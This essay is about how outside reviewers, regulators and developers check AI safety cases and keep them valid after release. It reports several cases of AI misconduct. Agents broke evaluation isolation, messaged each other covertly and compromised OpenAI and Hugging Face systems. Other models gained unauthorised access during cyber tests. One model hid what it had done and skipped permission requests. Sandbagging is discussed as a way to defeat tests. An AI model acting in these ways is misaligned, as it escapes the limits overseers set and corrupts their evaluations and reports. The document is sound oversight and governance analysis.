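Before Model M goes on sale, someone has to read its safety case and decide whether to believe it. The developer is badly placed to do this alone because it wrote the argument, it wants the revenue, and its staff have had months to get used to the weak points. An outside reviewer should work in a fixed order, because an early failure can make the later checks pointless. For example, if the claim covers the wrong system, even a perfect statistical analysis is useless.

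### A reviewer's eight steps

1. Fix the claim and its scope. The reviewer writes down which system the claim covers, who will use it, what harm counts, over what period, and what decision depends on it. This step fails if two careful readers give different answers, for example about whether the claim covers stolen weights.
2. Check that the steps follow. The reviewer pretends that all the evidence is perfect and asks whether the top-level claim could still be false. If it could, the argument has a gap that no further testing will close.
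3. Check that the threat paths are complete. The reviewer makes a list before reading the developer's, then compares the two. Failure is a path that the developer left out without giving a reason, such as misuse by an employee before the monitor is running.
4. Weigh each item of evidence. For every test result, the reviewer asks how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. A clean record counts for little if a dangerous model would probably have produced one too.
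5. Search for defeaters. The reviewer tries to write the best argument that Model M is dangerous. This step fails if the developer can't answer a serious objection, or if its own list contains only trivial ones.
6. Look for shared failures. Suppose the developer used one list of dangerous topics both to train the monitor and to brief the hired attackers. A topic missing from the list might get past the monitor, and the attackers would never have tried it.
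7. Recompute the numbers from the original records. If one of Model M's 3,000 trial attacks succeeded and the developer wrote it off as a testing error, the upper bound on the share that gets through is about 0.16 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The added risk could then be 1.6 in 100,000 a year, so the developer hasn't supported its claim.
8. Record what stays open. Each unanswered doubt needs an estimate of how much it could raise the risk and the name of the person who accepts it. A promise to investigate further is a failure.

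### The review of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this safety case by six outsiders, who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified its top-level claim at the start and could comment on their draft at the end.

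Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning a usable understanding of itself and its surroundings. It also argues that Gemini lacks at least one of these. If both claims are right, a misaligned Gemini could not cause severe harm.

The reviewers found the scope of the safety case unclear. In its diagram of the argument, the company wrote that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the abstract it wrote only that the model is "almost certainly incapable", and in much of the text it restricted the claim to scheming. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. The company also didn't define severe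 harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They do say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and that the case was more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a model.

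Barrett and colleagues then drew up their own threat paths. In some, a model causes harm directly. In others, it weakens the company's safety systems, and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening doesn't require scheming, because staff could come to rely too much on AI. The reviewers also noticed that Google DeepMind's framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories, which leaves out a malicious person working with a scheming model. RobotCorp's safety case also had trouble with this combination.

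The most damaging objection was to the first branch, where Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found no case studies or formal analysis supporting this premise, and they found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, but no stealth.

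CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as written. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither incident shows that a single careless change can kill a thousand people. An argument limited to thousand-death events might therefore survive this objection, but Google DeepMind didn't make that narrower argument.

### Why the tests gave only weak support

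The second branch relies on Gemini's mostly poor results on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness. Two of the reviewers weighed this evidence by comparing how likely such results would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model without dangerous stealth fails the tests 95 percent of the time, while a model with it fails 10 percent of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from a model without dangerous stealth, so a reviewer who started with even odds should become about 90 percent confident that the model lacks it. If the dangerous model would instead fail half the time, because the tests don't resemble real work or because it holds back, the ratio drops to 1.9 and confidence rises only to about 66 percent. Getting from even odds to the 99.9 percent that Model M's argument requires would take a ratio of about 1,000.

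The reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They didn't publish ratios of their own because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests too closely related. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The grades for situational awareness were the same.

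The reviewers found less support for the broad claim than for the narrow one because they doubted that the tests represented the real abilities well, or that the results would carry over to real use. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. A model in daily use might also have tools and accumulated context that it lacked in the tests. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline but thought the grades themselves "not directly useful".

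### What stayed open

The most serious open defeater was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Google DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini hadn't done this. The problem is awkward because a model needs some stealth and situational awareness to sandbag convincingly, and the tests were meant to measure those abilities.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could also spoil both sets of tests at once. The argument is therefore less robust than it looks, even though Gemini would need both abilities to be dangerous.

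A second group of open defeaters concerned human oversight. The company hadn't specified what the oversight consisted of, and the comparison with employees is loose. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. The humans checking them get tired and come to trust them. If nobody monitors the model effectively, it doesn't need stealth. The reviewers also objected that the case treats each ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model could have part of it.

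Google DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters and called them important. It still expected the argument to hold for the near future, but it didn't estimate how much risk each defeater added or explain why that risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can accept the residual risk of a safety case with unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this would block every safety case, since some doubt always remains. Their own recommendation is more workable because it allows doubts to remain if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk from each.

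The reviewers didn't assess overall confidence because the argument hadn't passed the logical checks. They had noticed many of the problems when they first read the case individually, before any structured analysis. They say that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. The full review took about four person-months, but a few experienced readers might find the worst gaps in days, which is encouraging for companies that complain about delay.

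The reviewers saw only what Google DeepMind had published. They found no hazard log, no target for reducing risk and no summary of residual risk, but the company could have such documents internally, and only a reviewer with more access could check.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with increasing access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the eight-claim argument about misalignment in the August 2026 report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR says the company's feedback led to minor changes and altered none of METR's conclusions. In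 October, thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

In the report, Anthropic makes a separate claim that its threat modelling is adequate, which gives reviewers something specific to challenge. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch mistakes, but Claude can't serve as an independent check on whether Claude models are misaligned.

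METR had far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it disagreed about their capability level and found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

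METR based a companion analysis on about 11 weeks of access to data and interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR's staff didn't fully agree, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

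A disagreement about a threshold matters to a safety case even when both sides think the risk is low, because the threshold determines which mitigations and arguments the developer must provide. If the developer places a model one level too low, the mistake may cause no harm this time, but it shows that the developer's warning system is slow to detect when a model has reached a higher level.

Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about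 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe.

It is harder to show that outside reviews have changed Anthropic's conclusions. Between February and August 2026, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to how the models behaved in evaluations.

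The terms of access have changed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know what reviewers left out to avoid one.

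### The review rules in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review.

These conditions leave a large gap for claims like those about Model M. A model could be well past both weapons thresholds without triggering a compulsory review. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, and METR differed with it on a very similar question. So far the company has sought more review than its policy requires, but a safety case shouldn't depend on the company continuing to do so.

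The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they need reasons to be candid, which rules out a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

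In a compulsory review, reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether it has enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge the redactions and state whether any are material to their disagreements. Apart from confidential details, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

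The weakest part is the timing, because the formal outside review can arrive after the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development or deployment goes ahead before sending it to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewers get it up to a week later. Staff usually seek informal outside comments earlier, and Anthropic says it is trying to hold the formal review sooner. A critical review could still lead to the withdrawal of a product already on sale, but that is a much harder decision than delaying a release.

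About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that every report came out on time without checking whether any of them was correct.

### Who can check, and who can stop a release

An internal board sees more of the evidence than any other reviewer, but it is also the least independent. At Google DeepMind, a group outside the development team runs the final safety tests, using data that the developers haven't seen. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviews the results and "informs release decisions", according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously. That many informed readers may be a better safeguard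 than one committee, although they all have a stake in the company's success.

Paying an evaluator creates a conflict of interest, because a firm that delivers bad news may not get the next contract. METR accepts donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. Embedded evaluators face a subtler pressure because they work every day beside the people whose work they judge. GovAI observed that Anthropic's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Embedding evaluators addresses this, provided they can look for evidence that nobody has offered them.

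Government bodies differ more in power than in expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. It can find serious problems, and reported an incident of unsanctioned behaviour during its tests of Claude Mythos 5, but it has no legal power to block a release. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require an audit of the safety argument.

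The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice also asks developers to use independent evaluators in many cases.

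| Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Company's internal board | Internal test results | Advises or decides, depending on the company |
| Barrett and colleagues, on Gemini 2.5 | Published documents | None |
| METR, on misalignment at Anthropic | Internal risk report | None, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's own risk staff see | None, but publishes its findings |
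| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | The Commission can order restriction or withdrawal |

No reviewer in the table has both METR's daily access and the Commission's power to act. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That could give more reviewers access, but it would not give them the power to stop a release.

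### Bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues did this in the Gemini review. They also had each reviewer assess the case alone before any discussion, so that the first confident speaker wouldn't decide the outcome.

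This replaces one bias with another, because reviewers who look for faults will find some in any document, and not all of them matter. For example, the Gemini reviewers listed the "or" in the second branch as a breach of their preferred format, although the logic is sound. A decision-maker needs to know which findings could change the risk by a factor of ten and which are matters of style.

The worst failure of a safety case on record is probably that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, probably when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer had completed the fleet's safety case shortly before. In 2009 the official Nimrod Review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because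 it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and an independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly.

An AI developer could easily repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod, because many people feel that a chatbot is "safe anyway" when hundreds of millions have used it without disaster. The eight steps would have caught the Nimrod's open hazards only if the reviewer had read the document and been willing to refuse to sign it.

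Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are at particular risk of becoming paper safety because they have moved so far from established practice. They say AI researchers start too late in development and also split the argument into pieces, such as a safety case for pre-training alone, which obscures how decisions at one stage affect the next. They also criticise the suggestion that organisational culture matters mainly for weak systems, since safety depends more on the people running a system as it becomes more capable and opaque.

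The Gemini review supports them on this point. One of its three counter-cases (structured arguments against deployment) is that tests of a finished model can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, so the developer must also show that its processes and organisation are sound. Aviation and nuclear regulators already expect this.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Some AI researchers want a critic to write an opposing document for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Haddon-Cave had recommended the new name to keep people's attention on risk. That is a fair correction of the history, but the Gemini counter-cases served much the same purpose as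 the proposed opposing document and revealed real problems.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, because Greenblatt's criticism applies to a safety case written in the two weeks before launch, while Feakins and colleagues describe one that the developer began two years earlier.

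### Testing the person who signs

A sound safety case and an honest review don't help if the executive making the decision hasn't understood them. Engineers used to learn a system's dangers by writing its safety case. This is becoming a less reliable way to learn them, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now produce a fluent safety case that nobody has thought through.

In the same August 2026 work that introduced RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues proposed requiring decision-makers to demonstrate their understanding. Each would sign a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that the signer understands enough to make the decision. It would cover four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why the company framed the decision that way. The signer would have to show that they can explain, reason with, predict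 from, challenge and revise each subject, for a total of twenty things to test.

To test prediction for Model M, the chief executive might be asked how the estimated risk would change if ten people a year made a serious attempt instead of one. Someone who has understood the argument will answer that it rises tenfold and exceeds the limit. To test challenge, they might be asked which single assumption they would attack if they worked for a rival. The signer also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters, and notes any remaining unease, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a clue to defeaters that nobody has put into words. Signers may defer to experts on some points but must justify doing so.

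Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all twenty combinations but haven't tried them on anyone, so nobody knows whether people who score well also make good decisions. A company could coach its chief executive for an afternoon, or let staff write the answers, and the statement would become a formality. An outsider asking unannounced questions in person would be harder to fool. Even a crude test might be useful, because an executive who can't say what would make Model M's safety case false has no basis for signing it.

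## Keeping the case valid and acting when it fails

The executive who signs Model M's safety case approves an argument that holds only for a stated setting, as it was on the day of signing. That setting starts to change as soon as the model goes on sale. The developer updates the model and connects it to new tools. Customers find better ways to prompt it, attackers share what works, and defences outside the company get stronger or weaker. The test results may still be accurate, but only for the earlier setting.

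### Expiry dates and reopening conditions

An expiry date deals with slow changes. Suppose better prompting and software steadily increase the help that attackers get from Model M, so that its risk doubles every *d* months. If the yearly risk starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> and the limit is *L*, the time until the risk reaches the limit is:

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{R_0}\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at half the limit and doubles every six months. The case then lasts six months. If the risk starts at an eighth of the limit, the case lasts 18 months. A developer that needs two months to write and review a new case has to start two months before the current one expires. Mitigations that stop exactly 99.9 percent of attempts put Model M's risk at the limit, so a case built on that figure would expire on the first day.

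To handle sudden changes, a safety case needs reopening conditions, which are observations that oblige the developer to review the case immediately. The developer should agree on them before release, when nobody yet has a product to defend, and tie each one to a single assumption so that staff know which part of the argument has failed. The reopening conditions for Model M might look like this.

| Assumption | Reopening condition | First response |
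|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted help adds at most 1 percentage point to an attempt's chance of success | A repeated test shows a larger gain, or staff propose connecting the model to laboratory equipment | Keep the new tool switched off |
| People make about one serious attempt a year | Evidence of a second attempt within twelve months | Restrict biology answers to vetted customers |
| Mitigations stop 99.9 percent of attempts | Anyone demonstrates a jailbreak that works on every kind of request | Switch off the affected answers the same day |
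| Companies that make DNA to order check what customers want it for | A large supplier stops checking | Recalculate the risk without that defence |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Any sign of unauthorised access to them | Alert the authorities |

The last response is weak because the developer can't retrieve a stolen file. Some assumptions can't be restored once they fail, so the case needs more margin on those from the start.

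A condition for reopening the case has to balance false alarms against missed changes. If serious attempts average one a year and occur independently, a developer that reopens the case after two attempts in a year will do so needlessly in about 26 percent of years. Waiting for four attempts would cut false alarms to about 2 percent of years. But if the true average had risen to three, waiting for four would detect the change in only 35 percent of years, compared with 80 percent when waiting for two. Reopening after two seems better here, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, while a missed change could mean running at three times the permitted risk. These figures assume that the developer hears about every attempt, but it will miss some.

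A "dynamic safety case" is a safety case that the developer updates continuously from live data. The developer links each assumption to a measurement, such as how often hired attackers get past the monitor each week. When a measurement crosses its limit, software marks the assumption and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and people decide what to do. The cyberattack fragment that Barrett and colleagues assessed includes a commitment of this kind, to detect an attack and shut the system down within seven days.

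This is much better than leaving the document unread after launch, but it works only for things the developer can measure, and no dashboard can show how many people are secretly planning an attack. Frequent updating also makes it easy to adjust a limit whenever a measurement crosses it, so the developer should keep the top-level claim and risk limit fixed unless an outside party approves a change.

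### Anthropic's reporting intervals

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The criteria for internal models don't explicitly include weapons risks, although an employee could misuse such a model to make a weapon.

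Reassessing models too often can be counterproductive. Anthropic used to reassess its models every three months, but found that the deadline made teams focus on repeating evaluations instead of improving them. In October 2024 it switched to reassessing after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

The regular reports can reveal gradual changes among users and attackers, and the extra analyses cover sudden jumps in ability. Neither is designed for a safeguard that suddenly fails. Both triggers for an extra analysis concern new or more capable models, and a regular report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a change the day after that cut-off might not have to appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes to its own mitigations don't significantly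 increase risk, but a safety case for Model M would also need a rule for changes that other people make.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to re-evaluate a safety assessment if new data appears, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is less specific than a reopening condition, which would state which data require a review.

### The assumption that failed at OpenAI

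In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had fewer safeguards than its products, so safety depended heavily on isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another got both. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

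The breach refuted the assumption that isolation alone would contain highly capable models. It also cast doubt on the assumption that staff would recognise a failure of isolation and stop the work. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages through a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to the same board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

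After an outage on 5 July, a security team closed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, and evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw the problem. Under the seven-day promise in Barrett and colleagues' fragment, the case would have failed in early June.

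A safety case that relied on isolation should have included something like this:

> These models run with reduced safeguards, so this case depends on keeping them off the internet and apart from one another. Anyone who sees either barrier fail must tell the head of the evaluation, who will stop every run the same day. Runs will resume only after someone outside the team has explained the failure and tested the repair. If a model gets out, a separate monitor will stop it before it can reach another organisation's systems.

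The first condition would have stopped the runs in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The condition therefore has to specify who tells whom. The rule about resuming matters just as much, because fixing one weakness didn't show that the agents couldn't find another.

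The last sentence would have required a protection that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A safety case for OpenAI's products could therefore have been sound even while its evaluations were unprotected. Nobody died in the breach, but Model M's claim covers internal use and the model's own actions. If Model M's developer had assigned those branches a tiny share of the risk limit because the model was isolated, an incident like this would remove the justification.

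### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, as saying that staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements.

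OpenAI redesigned its isolation so that compromising one workload or service wouldn't by itself open a path to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

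Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time a monitoring model caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

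The September incident supports OpenAI's decision not to rely on sandboxing alone, since the second layer worked. It is also strong evidence against any confident claim about the sandbox. If a safety case had put the yearly chance of an escape at 1 percent, the probability of two independent escapes within three months would be about one in 320,000. A developer that saw two such escapes should conclude that the estimate was wrong, even if it has fixed both weaknesses.

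### Safety cases for training and reviews at each stage

Eight days after the second escape, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case should document how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情, describes the review procedure. A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

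The guidelines also set two conditions for reopening the case. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate its plan for pausing the affected runs, even if staff haven't proved that the case has failed.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants board members and technical staff to have vetoes. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which is useful because blocked attempts are much more common than successful ones and can reveal a change in the model before anyone is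 harmed.

In November, OpenAI explained how its protections change as a model passes its safety reviews and moves from research to employees and then to customers. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. Employees then give the model wider access, so its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. Each move therefore invalidates the previous safety case. For example, an argument that a model is safe because it has no internet access can't show that a product that browses the web is safe.

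According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This condition was missing in May.

OpenAI has also begun to connect safety cases to the infrastructure that runs its models. Its central Control Room system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The software checks whether the job still has permission each time the job requests output from the model, and refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down. OpenAI could use the same link to enforce expiry dates by withdrawing permission from every job whose safety case has lapsed.

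The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In the summer, that decision took weeks. Even under the August rules, 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to investigate it would make up about 99 percent of the total delay.

These practices specify who must agree and when work must stop, but they don't require a particular probability of catastrophe. The September guidelines call for a risk assessment, and neither thezvi's outline nor 卜淑情's summary of them mentions a numerical limit. In November, the question for each stage was whether the combined protections were "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", which a reviewer can answer without giving a number. Anthropic researchers went further in 2024, writing that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

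### Choosing what to do when the case fails

A developer whose case has failed can restrict who uses the model and for what, strengthen the mitigations, delay the next release, or withdraw the model. How quickly it must act depends on how badly the case has failed. Suppose a new jailbreak raises the share of attempts that get past Model M's mitigations from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The risk rises to four in 100,000 a year, so each month uses up a third of the yearly limit, and the developer may have time to retrain the monitor. If the jailbreak defeats every mitigation, the yearly limit is used up in about nine hours under the simple threat-path formula, so the developer should restrict the model before looking for a repair.

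Restriction is usually the fastest response and the easiest to reverse. Withdrawal is the most complete, but it can't take back advice that customers have already received. Model M's claim covers deaths whenever they happen, so withdrawing the model halfway through the year removes only the risk from the remaining six months of use. Going back to an older model may not help, because the same jailbreak may work on it and its own safety case may have expired.

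A developer loses much less by delaying if the problem appears before release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI abandoned in September 2026. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, so it kept most of the work.

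The decision shows that a company can act on a warning without estimating the probability of mass death. A model that hides its actions weakens any argument that depends on monitoring, and OpenAI could see that this model was worse than the last one. But comparing each model only with its predecessor is risky over the long run. If every version is 5 percent more dangerous than the last and reviewers accept each increase as too small to matter, the fifteenth update will be about twice as dangerous as the original.

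### Whether a developer may proceed because others will

Sometimes none of these responses brings the risk within the limit, and the developer's remaining argument is that stopping wouldn't make the world safer. Anthropic's policy allows this argument. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, it can still justify going ahead partly because of how little risk it adds to what other AI systems unavoidably pose. Model M's claim is stricter because its baseline assumes no comparable AI exists. When Anthropic argues from this added risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

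Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does |
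| A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table lists no commitment to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The first two commitments apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, so Model M's knowledge of weapons wouldn't trigger either one.

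The argument for proceeding is strongest when attackers can easily switch products. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, and Model M's mitigations stop only 99 percent of attempts. Model M's risk on its own baseline is one in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit. But anyone planning an attack would choose the rival's model, so withdrawing Model M might save almost nobody. The developer would also lose revenue that pays for safety research and some of its influence over the industry. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reserved a similar option in 2025 to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't increase.

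GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund broadly accept this reasoning. They point out that Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause in a footnote, so its promise to pause was always conditional. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than leave in place a promise it doesn't expect to honour.

They also identify one of the main dangers, which is that a company under pressure to release has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. Small increases also compound. If ten successive releases each raise the industry's total risk by 10 percent, every developer can call its own contribution modest, but the total rises by about 160 percent. A company that proceeds also loses the chance to send a signal by pausing. Williams and Freund think a pause could push governments and competitors to act, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk while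 justifying deployment would get much less attention.

OpenAI recently stopped training twice and held back a model within about three months, which shows that pausing is possible but not how much it harms a developer's competitive position. InfoCom reports that the company says its pause hurt it competitively and that it acted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Altman and Brockman want common standards for this reason. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the case for relying on marginal risk, but until one exists, a cautious company has to guess what its competitors will do.

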